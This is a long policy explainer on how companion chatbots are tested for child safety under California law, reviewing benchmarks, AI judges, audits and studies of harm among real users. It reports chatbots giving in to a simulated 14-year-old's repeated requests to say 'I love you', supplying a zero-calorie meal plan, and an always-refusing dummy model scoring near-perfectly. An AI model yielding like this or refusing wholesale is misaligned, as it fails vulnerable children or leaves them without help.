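Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number is hard to interpret because an operator could raise it by showing a crisis line to everyone who mentions a bad day, and a low number could mean either that few users were in danger or that the chatbot missed them. The report would be much more useful if it also gave the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, the time from flag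 to alert, and the number of alerts that reviewers held back because a parent might be the danger.

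## Testing a chatbot before release

Before releasing a chatbot, an operator can test it for dangerous replies by having adults or software pose as children. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators to complete a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. The law leaves nearly every choice about testing to the operator, and those choices can determine whether the chatbot appears safe.

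*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most fully documented public test. Researchers from Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots about mental health, medical questions and relationships.

### Choosing the risks and writing the scenarios

A test starts with a list of risks. Of the 22 criteria in SAFE-Teen, 14 concern acute dangers such as suicide, self-harm, abuse and eating disorders, six concern medical and therapeutic limits such as not diagnosing the user, and two concern the teenager's relationship with the chatbot. None concerns homework or privacy, so a chatbot could do well on SAFE-Teen and still write a student's essays or collect their home address.

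Adam's Law requires the risk assessment to summarize "any evaluation of each covered harm," according to the text reproduced by GovBuddy. The covered harms are broad, such as severe emotional harm, so the operator decides what to test within each one. An operator that never ran an evaluation could also argue that the word "any" means it has nothing to summarize. A standard should name specific risks and require a result for each.

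The next step is to turn each risk into situations to test. Twelve clinicians who treat adolescents helped design SAFE-Teen. They described 106 cases, specifying the teenager's age, history and available support, along with an opening message, facts to reveal later and what a safe reply would contain. A second clinician checked each case for realism.

The team then expanded the 106 scenarios into 983 variants by branching. When a chatbot offered help, for example, software copied the conversation and continued it twice, once with the teenager accepting and once declining. Other branches changed how much the teenager disclosed or how they reacted to a refusal. Because the copies are identical up to the branch, a consistent difference afterward shows the effect of the teenager's behavior.

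California requires the operator to cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted and to describe any other evaluations. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why. This is one of the law's better provisions, because a company can train a model on published test questions until it passes. The operator must also describe any child-safety experts it consulted about new test methods, but it doesn't have to consult any.

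### Playing the child

Nobody can ethically ask a suicidal 14-year-old to test an untested chatbot, so testers need a substitute. SAFE-Teen used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to write a simulated teenager's replies to the chatbot. It chose this model after clinicians rated the model's conversations "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. No teenagers checked the messages, and clinicians may not know how a 14-year-old writes when no adult is reading.

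Adam's Law doesn't say who should play the child in safety tests, and it requires real children for only one kind of test. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. This is a sensible use of real children because they can look for a crisis button without being in danger.

Each SAFE-Teen conversation lasted up to 20 exchanges. SAFE-Teen tested every variant both without a system prompt and with a "teen-aware" prompt based on OpenAI's principles for minors. The teen-aware prompt specified that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to prioritize safety, discourage emotional dependence and encourage support from real people.

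### Scoring the replies and checking the scorer

Scoring 32,555 conversations on 22 criteria takes more than 700,000 judgments, so the team used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the judge. For each conversation, the judge marked every criterion as passed, partly passed, failed or not applicable.

To check the judge, ten clinicians scored 30 conversations, with three clinicians on each, before seeing its verdicts. At least two of the three gave the same answer on 612 items, and the judge matched them on 91% of these. On most of the 612, the right answer was that the criterion didn't apply, and only 58 tested whether the judge could tell a good reply from a bad one. On those 58, its agreement with the clinicians was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

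The clinicians' agreement with one another was lower, at 0.55. They differed, for example, on how far a chatbot should probe for danger when probing might introduce a worry the teenager didn't have. A better judge can't resolve that kind of disagreement, so published test results should include how often the human experts disagreed with one another as well as how often the judge matched them.

California doesn't require operators to check their scoring against human experts. An operator could have its own model grade its chatbot and would only have to describe the method in general terms.

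### Setting a pass mark

SAFE-Teen reports failure rates but doesn't set a pass mark. *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, from Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, sets a current minimum of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures. The Institute rates each harm it finds by severity and likelihood. It rates a severe harm "High" risk even if it is unlikely, and "Unacceptable" if it is any more likely than that. The Institute doesn't average its ratings, because a chatbot's good privacy settings shouldn't make up for its failures with suicidal teenagers.

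Adam's Law requires the operator to take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds, but sets no pass mark. The operator can therefore release a chatbot with a known failure rate and defend its measures later if a prosecutor objects.

### What SAFE-Teen found

Across all criteria, the teen-aware prompt cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. All 18 chatbots did better with the prompt, but their failure rates still ranged from 7.5% for one version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

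| Risk area | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Acute harm** | 37.1% (1,498 of 4,043) | 24.5% (1,013 of 4,131) |
| **Medical and therapeutic limits** | 47.4% (1,325 of 2,795) | 32.0% (841 of 2,626) |
| **Relationship with the chatbot** | 51.8% (851 of 1,644) | 14.3% (232 of 1,618) |
| **All criteria** | 43.3% (3,674 of 8,482) | 24.9% (2,086 of 8,375) |

The failure rates are percentages of ratings, not of conversations. Each rating covers one criterion for one chatbot in one scenario, and it counts only if the criterion applied. A chatbot that failed a criterion in one branch of a nine-branch scenario was marked as failing it for the whole scenario, so the 43.3% isn't a teenager's chance of having a bad conversation. When the team counted each branch separately, the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% in branches where the teenager accepted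 help and 23.7% in branches where the teenager declined it.

Counting the worst branch of a conversation is reasonable for a safety test, since a chatbot that responds safely only to cooperative teenagers isn't safe. But the result isn't comparable with that of a test that counts each conversation once.

The improvement also varied widely between criteria. With the prompt, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. Failures to respond properly to recent self-harm stayed near 75% of the cases in which it came up, and failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. These two criteria barely affect the overall failure rate because they come up less often. Emotional dependence came up in 1,523 ratings with the prompt, while indirect suicide risk came up in 435 without it. The relationship criteria account for 619 of the 1,588 failures that disappeared, so an operator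 could substantially reduce its overall failure rate without its chatbot getting any better at recognizing when a teenager is suicidal.

The 15% and the 75% also come from different scales. On emotional dependence, the judge could give partial credit, and 67% of replies received it with the prompt, up from 42% without it. Only about 18% passed in full. On self-harm, replies could only pass or fail. To pass, a chatbot had to check for both suicidal intent and injury, so a kind reply that did not ask about the wound failed. The 75% means that chatbots usually missed a necessary question, not that they usually encouraged self-harm. This is consistent with Egal and Taskin's finding that chatbots rarely ask children an open question about possible abuse.

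The prompt worked best on behavior that it explicitly discouraged. Operators could try adding an instruction to ask about injuries, but they would need to test it, because chatbots can follow instructions less reliably when users push back. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 9.9 percentage points with the prompt, compared with 11.8 points without it.

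In one conversation without the prompt, a 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked it to say "I love you." It declined twice and explained that it had no feelings, so a test that stopped after one reply would have recorded a refusal. But on the third request it said the words as role-play, and several messages later it typed them with no explanation.

The team also read the reasoning that nine of the models produced before replying. When the reasoning identified a risk and included every step the criterion required, 14% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but left out some of those steps, 58% failed, not much less than the 66% that failed when it missed the risk. The risks that models identify may be easier to handle, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that operators should train models to respond to warning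 signs as well as spot them.

The "18 chatbots" are 17 models that the team reached through the connections companies sell to software developers. Muse Spark 1.3 is counted twice because it was tested with two different limits on how much it could reason before replying. With the prompt, it failed 14.5% of ratings at the lowest setting and 7.5% at the highest. An operator that tested the highest setting but gave teenagers the lowest would report about half the failure rate that teenagers face.

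### KORA's tests of models and apps

KORA has run one test of bare models and another of finished apps. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that models from nine providers failed in nearly half of scenarios on average. Anthropic's median score was 75%, OpenAI's was 55% and Mistral's was 13%. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart. Newer models weren't always safer; GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2.

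Models did worst on schoolwork, which most safety tests don't cover. They scored 16% on academic dishonesty and 14% on "cognitive atrophy," the risk that a child stops thinking for herself. Every model scored higher in KORA when told that it was talking to a child of a particular age, with an average gain of 26 points. SAFE-Teen found the same pattern with a different prompt and newer models, which makes this one of the better-supported results in the field. This result also makes age assurance more valuable, because an operator has to know a user's age to give it to the model.

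In the second test, software posed as a child in 11 popular apps. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations failed. The best app got a B and the worst an E. Seven apps gave the simulated child advice on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted the child's full name, home address and school routine without a warning. Eight had no real way to report abuse to an authority that could act on it.

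Flattery was the strongest predictor of a poor result. In the earlier test of models, the strongest predictor of a good result was how often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, which accounted for 77% of the variation in scores. Neither finding shows how to make a product safe. Eleven apps are too few to rank causes, and a judge that gives credit for mentioning an adult will favor models that do it often. Training a chatbot to end every reply with "talk to a trusted adult" might raise its score, but it would also annoy teenagers.

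KORA tested each app with 104 conversations, four for each of 26 risks. This is enough to give the app a rough overall grade but not to judge how it handles any one risk. KORA used the apps' default settings and set up a child's profile only where signing up required one. An app's grade could therefore barely reflect good protections for users who say they are teenagers, although it does show how the app treats a child who never gives an age.

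### CAREBench and the cost of refusing everything

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 500 single messages in 12 risk areas. In four areas, the user is a child, such as one who is attached to a chatbot or hopes it can replace a therapist. The other eight cover people who want to use AI against children, for example to write a grooming script or work out where someone took a photo.

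GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate, at 58.0%, and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest, at 2.3%. Even Claude Fable 5 did much worse than its average in some areas, failing 26% of the messages about replacing a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependence, but it failed almost none in several of the areas about people targeting children. A standard for minors' accounts should require separate results for these two kinds of risk, because a model that is excellent at refusing predators can still be mediocre at talking to lonely children.

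Three AI models graded the replies, with weights chosen to match the judgments of parents and a clinical psychologist. Claude Opus 4.6's grades counted for 70% of the score, and Claude models did well. Models may favor replies that resemble their own, so the result would be more convincing if AI judges from other companies produced the same ranking. SAFE-Teen also used a Claude judge, but there a Meta model did best with the prompt and an OpenAI model did best without it.

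The researchers also tested a "model" that answered everything with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request." The judges accepted 99.9% of its replies, which shows that they weren't penalizing replies just because the question was alarming. It also means that a chatbot that is useless to a child in trouble can get a nearly perfect score. The researchers say that CAREBench measures only failures to refuse or redirect and that developers should pair it with tests of excessive refusal. An operator that cites only CAREBench has shown very little about how its chatbot treats a child who needs help.

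### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT as a finished product. Its staff sent more than 4,000 prompts from ordinary accounts, about half before the teen version launched in August 2026 and half after. They used the same prompts both times, so the results show how ChatGPT's replies to teenagers changed.

The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk." The chatbot generally refused to provide self-harm methods, eating-restriction plans or sexual role-play, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. However, it fell below the 95% mark in three of five severe categories: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania.

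| On prompts where psychiatrists wanted a referral | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Named a crisis hotline** | 33% | 23% |
| **Named a specific kind of professional** | 68% | 58% |
| **Gave any of the accepted resources** | 77% | 74% |
| **Suggested a trusted adult** | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, virtually all of its replies to these prompts included one, often to check something such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterward, 13% did. This matters more than the small fall in referrals, because a chatbot that doesn't ask may never find out how serious the danger is.

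Some failures appear only when the whole app is tested, not just the model. When a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT interrupted to ask the tester to compare two versions of its reply. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked the tester to rate the app.

The Institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed over the summer, so the teen version might not have caused every difference. It also acknowledges that it didn't measure how consistently its testers scored replies and that all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area.

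OpenAI disputes more than the findings on parental alerts. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports three further objections:

- **Crisis hotlines.** OpenAI says its own larger-scale data shows that ChatGPT displayed hotline resources to minors more often during the period. Both sides could be right. The Institute repeated identical prompts, while OpenAI looked at real users, who may have raised the subject more often. An increase in displays doesn't show what share of the teenagers who needed a hotline got one.
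- **Age prediction.** Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, said they were 13 and discussed middle school for seven days, and ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks and that it adds some protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that prediction fails. But a 13-year-old could spend two weeks with weaker protections, which is a problem even if the system works as designed.
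- **Study Hours.** Parents can schedule hours when ChatGPT tutors instead of giving answers, and teenagers can leave that mode by deleting a tag from their message. OpenAI says it designed the feature to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. This dispute is about what the feature should do, and more testing won't settle it.

Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic among the Institute's funders, so the funding doesn't clearly favor either side.

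### Why the results differ

| Test | What it tested | Who played the child | Length | Who scored it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFE-Teen** | 18 model setups | AI | Up to 20 exchanges | AI | 43.3%, or 24.9% with the teen-aware prompt |
| **KORA, models** | 32 models | AI | Several exchanges | AI | Nearly half |
| **KORA, apps** | 11 finished apps | AI | Several exchanges | AI | 47% |
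| **CAREBench** | 7 models | AI-written prompts | One message | Three AI judges | 2.3% to 58.0% |
| **ChatGPT for Teens** | One finished app | Adults | One message to an hour | People | 26% of warranted referrals missed |

A chatbot's safety results can depend heavily on the design of the test. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate in CAREBench but ranked near the top for online safety among the models KORA tested. These results are compatible because GPT-5.4's failures in CAREBench came largely from requests to help people target children, while in KORA's test, software played the child.

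Torney's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* gives the Institute's own account of choosing between testing a model and testing a product. Testing a model thousands of times costs little, but it leaves out the filters, memory, age checks and crisis screens that a teenager would encounter. The product might be safer than the model because a filter catches bad replies, or less safe because cheaper settings or a friendly persona make replies worse. Testing a product by hand takes weeks, and the company may have changed it by the time the results appear.

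An operator can run thousands of automated conversations through its finished product, with the filters on and test accounts registered to minors, and have clinicians read the worst ones. Outsiders struggle to do this because operators block automated accounts. A standard should require operators to give approved outside testers access.

Short tests also miss failures that develop slowly. SAFE-Teen's 20 exchanges can show whether a chatbot gives in to repeated requests, but not how it behaves over months of nightly conversation. None of these studies involved real children, for good reasons, so it is unclear whether simulated teenagers are more direct, more persistent or easier to help than real ones.

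### What a perfect score can prove

A chatbot that has no failures in 1,000 independent test conversations could still, at 95% confidence, have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in the test is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003.

A good approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure. At the other extreme, if an app passed all four of KORA's conversations about a particular risk, its true failure rate for that risk could still be as high as 53%. (The approximation doesn't work for numbers that small, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

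The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but a thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to a thousand. SAFE-Teen's 983 variants come from 106 scenarios, so 106 is the safer number for estimating how a chatbot handles new situations. A perfect score on 106 independent scenarios would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.8%.

The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test conversations. If no test scenario includes a passing remark about a sore arm, testers can't learn how the chatbot would respond to one, even from three million conversations without a failure.

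### What California's auditors must check

The first independent audits under Adam's Law are due by January 2029. A chatbot released after that needs an audit first, and audits then recur every two years. An operator also needs an audit before substantially modifying a chatbot if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, which gives it a reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased. A standard could instead require an audit after any major change to the model, its memory or its persona.

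The auditor reports on whether the operator has set up policies and practices to comply with the law and followed them. The report must document the tests the operator used to see whether its safeguards worked, but the auditor doesn't have to hold any test conversations with the chatbot. An operator could therefore follow its policies and get a favorable report even if its chatbot missed most disclosures of self-harm. Auditors should test the chatbot themselves with scenarios the operator has never seen. CAREBench held back part of its pool of prompts for this purpose.

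The operator must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and publish a shorter one within 90 days. The attorney general can get the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential, so parents and schools will depend on the public summary. The law requires that summary to describe the results but does not require it to include a single failure rate.

The enacted text contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. If it does not, the section bars financial ties between auditor and operator and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other version omits both provisions, so operators should check the bill's status before hiring an auditor.

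### Signs of a weak test

Someone reading an operator's risk assessment or an audit summary should be suspicious if:

- the report gives one overall score without the result and number of cases for each risk;
- a chatbot that refused every request would have passed;
- every conversation ends after one reply, or the simulated child never argues;
- the testers used a different model, reasoning setting or system prompt from the one minors will get;
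- the testers ran each prompt once, although the chatbot can answer differently the next time;
- the operator had access to the exact test questions while it was training the model;
- an AI judge did the scoring and nobody compared it with experts on cases where the criterion applied;
- the report doesn't give the date of the test and the version of the product;
- the operator chose the pass mark after seeing the results.

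## Measuring harm among real users

ChatGPT gave a zero-calorie meal plan to a tester posing as a 13-year-old. The failed test showed a risk but harmed no one. Such tests cover only the chatbot's reply. For the risk to become harm, a real child would have to ask for such a plan, get a similar reply, act on it, and end up worse off than she would have been without the chatbot.

A chatbot can also pass every test and still do harm. For example, a girl might spend her evenings talking to a character instead of her friends, without any single reply being wrong. A standard therefore needs evidence from real users as well as from tests.

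### Incidents and court records

Lawsuits provide the best evidence that a particular chatbot failure happens outside a laboratory. They can establish what a chatbot told one child over several months, in more detail than any survey. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents, which may show what the company knew.

Lawsuits record alleged harms but not how many teenagers use chatbots, so they can't provide a rate of harm. More than a thousand Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide in a typical year, and 59% of that age group use ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, roughly 600 or more of the teenagers who died each year would have been users, and some of them would have talked to it about dying. The 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco can't show whether ChatGPT raises that number. A low number of suits wouldn't show that ChatGPT is safe either, since many families never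 see the conversations. Lawsuits also leave out cases where a chatbot helped, such as by persuading a suicidal child to wake his mother.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviews reports that link chatbots to psychosis. The number of cases it lists isn't the number of patients, because its numbered "cases" include a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students and an article proposing a clinical framework.

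### Company logs

The best-known figures from a company's own records come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

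Researchers can calculate rates from chat logs because the total is known, and the logs record what people typed rather than what they remember typing. But OpenAI gave no separate figures for minors, so the rate among teenagers could be well above or below 0.15%. The estimates also depend on the detector's sensitivity, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

The figures also don't show what ChatGPT caused. The 1.2 million presumably include people who were suicidal before they opened the app, and some who first admitted it to ChatGPT. If the share rose next year, it could be because more users were in danger, the detector had improved, or people trusted the chatbot more.

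OpenAI also estimated that an update led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. This estimate comes from real conversations, which makes it more useful than a benchmark score, but it measures only the chatbot's replies, not what happens to a child after the conversation.

Outsiders can sometimes collect their own records. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux et al., 2026) analyzed what 3,363 American minors typed into AI apps, collected through a keyboard that came with a parental monitoring app called Aura. Each day that a child used a particular app counted as one observation. Of 42,355 observations, 62% involved using AI as a tool, 15% sexual role-play and 15% violence. Violence and sexual or romantic role-play, which few children would volunteer in a survey, were relatively more common among younger users.

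These percentages describe days, so a child who chats daily counts far more than one who tried an app twice. The keyboard didn't record the chatbots' replies. All the families had chosen to monitor their children, and nearly all used Apple devices. Several of the researchers work for Aura, which sells the monitoring app.

### Surveys

Researchers can use surveys to ask about friends, sleep and mood, which chat logs rarely cover. But a survey given only once can't show whether chatbot use came before or after the problems users report.

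The largest survey of minors cited here covers 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, and those students were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention nonprofit, similarly found that among more than 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, those who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts.

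Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed research, says in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data can't show whether AI contributed to the distress or distressed students turned to AI. Some of those suicide attempts may have happened before the student used a chatbot. The sample is also self-selected. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* says that the students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation, and a school may enroll because it is worried about its students.

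What people use a chatbot for can matter more than how much they use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that among Character.AI users, more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, while use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Measuring only hours of use would have missed the link between companionship and lower well-being.

Research on adults shows that a follow-up can change the conclusion. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found a modest association between greater AI use and more depressive symptoms. The survey covered 20,847 people, 10.3% of whom used AI daily, according to HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* (2026). At ages 45 to 64, daily users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression, the medical news site HMP Global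 Learning Network reports. But a study using three waves of survey data found no evidence that frequent use made adults more depressed later, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

### Studies that follow people over time

Surveying the same people twice shows whether chatbot use predicts later distress or distress predicts later use. It can't rule out that something else, such as a divorce, causes both.

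In the most relevant study of teenagers, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, the study found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The teenagers seem to have used chatbots partly to escape from their problems. These findings count against the idea that chatbots simply make healthy teenagers ill, but they don't settle whether chatbots help or hurt those who are already struggling. Psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR, in a story republished by OPB, that preliminary data suggest the link may run both ways.

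The answer can also depend on how researchers measure loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

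*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct link to their later well-being, although the paper's full title includes the claim that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being." The negative links were indirect and very small, about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to be intensive users a year later, and intensive users at that point spent less time with other people and felt worse.

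The researchers measured that later use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so, as with a one-time survey, they can't tell which caused which. People who felt worse that month may have stayed home and opened the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second time, and the users who were harmed most may have been especially hard to reach.

### Controlled trials

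Random assignment deals with reverse causation, because lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group. But trials tend to be short and small, and most have involved adults.

OpenAI and MIT ran one of the largest studies of how chatbots affect their users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), explains that the researchers registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

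The differences between the assigned groups were very small. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Across all groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly during the trial. The season could explain both changes, because every participant used a chatbot and there was no group without one for comparison.

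The trial's most quoted finding is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the trial did not randomly assign how long people chatted, so lonely people may have chosen to chat longer.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, half of them for two weeks and half for one day. Loneliness in the two-week group fell by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. If the groups started out equal, the average person in the two-week group would end up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations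 among the 442 people who answered.

These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. A homework assistant could have the same side effect on a teenager who used to call a classmate, and limiting companionship features would not prevent it. The effect was about the same for light and heavy daily users, so the results don't support counting minutes of use, but it was larger for people with older accounts.

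The participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week and knew how long they had gone without it, so their answers may partly reflect what they expected to feel. The one-day group reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of Replika with three weeks of word games. It found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among 183 people, and the word games were more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But a trial of that size, comparing final scores alone, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. This study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

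### Benefits, and what the child would otherwise have done

The evidence that chatbots can help young people is stronger than the evidence that they harm them, but it mostly concerns chatbots built for that purpose. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomized trials of chatbots designed to improve mental health or encourage healthy habits, mainly among people aged 15 to 39. On average, the chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations, so the typical user was less distressed than about 64% of the comparison group. They reduced depressive symptoms by 0.43 standard deviations.

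The review's reliable results came from chatbots that select replies from a prepared set. Its results for chatbots that generate replies, such as ChatGPT, were inconclusive, so an operator can't cite it as evidence that a romantic chatbot character is good for 14-year-olds.

Trials with the teenagers who most need help are also difficult to complete. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that ended early, for young people on psychiatric waiting lists in Japan.

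Whether a chatbot harms a child depends on what the child would have done without it. Even a good chatbot may leave a girl worse off if she would otherwise have talked to her sister, while a mediocre one may help if she would have told nobody. Four in ten American teenagers with major depression in the past year received no mental health services, according to figures cited by The Washington Times (2026).

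The Jed Foundation and a partner surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, 12% of whom had used AI for their mental health. Of those, 65% said they had no one they trusted to confide in. The foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* adds that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to positive experiences over time, and that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care. People who can't get care may already have more serious problems, so this finding doesn't prove that replacing care with AI hurt them.

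Many young people use chatbots in addition to other help. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12- to 21-year-olds, and The Washington Times reports that use was widespread even among those already receiving care. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of the adolescents in one survey in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, mostly alongside conventional help.

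A ban gives researchers a chance to see what happens when teenagers lose access to a chatbot. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, researchers who had surveyed its teenage users beforehand could have learned whether those users went back to friends, moved to another app or felt worse.

### What the FTC asked the companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor" their chatbots' effects on minors. Insurance Journal (2025) lists them as Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's developer. The orders were for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. On harm, the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) demanded:

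- monthly figures on how long and how often people in each age group chatted, including the heaviest 5% of users;
- what harms the company looked for before and after release, with the measures and thresholds it used;
- each reply the company had linked to a harm, with its date, the user's age group and what the company did about it;
- complaints about minors, sorted by topic;
- all research on how the product affects users, with the number and ages of the people studied;
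- internal data on minors' use, including the time of day.

This list is better than anything in the state laws. Its main flaw is that its definition of "negative impact" covers "any actual or potential adverse effect," so a company could add a failed test and an injured child to the same total. A reporting rule should require separate counts of actual and potential harm.

The public may learn little from the answers, because the FTC can report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Publication can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. OpenAI released its crisis estimates about six weeks after the chatbot orders. They include some of the information the FTC had requested, but not the breakdown by age.

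### The dispute over social media

Researchers have far more data on social media than on chatbots, and they still disagree about how much social media harms adolescents. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge object that combining all screen use and both sexes hides a larger association among girls who use social media heavily. Orben and colleagues later found that heavier social media use at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, predicted lower life satisfaction after a year.

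Studies that follow children over time haven't settled the matter. AJMC's *Increased Social Media Use Linked to Rising Depressive Symptoms in Early Adolescents* (2025) reports that in a large American cohort, greater social media use came before more depressive symptoms, but not the reverse. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for chatbot dependence, so regulators shouldn't assume that social media and chatbots affect children in the same way.

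A chatbot can seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is tiny. If it made 2% of teenagers lonelier by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of what Zhao and colleagues measured. But researchers who test twenty subgroups for such harm should expect about one to look affected by chance, so they need to name in advance the groups they are worried about.

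The two sides also disagree about whether safety or harm has to be proven, and the same evidence can fail to prove either. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. That December, a National Academies committee found that research did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population.

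Applied to chatbots, the Surgeon General's approach would justify a rule once a failure had been documented and could plausibly lead to serious harm. The cases and tests already meet that standard for replies that encourage suicide. The approach would also require the company to show that its product was safe, but a company can hardly ever prove this, so the approach could justify restricting almost anything.

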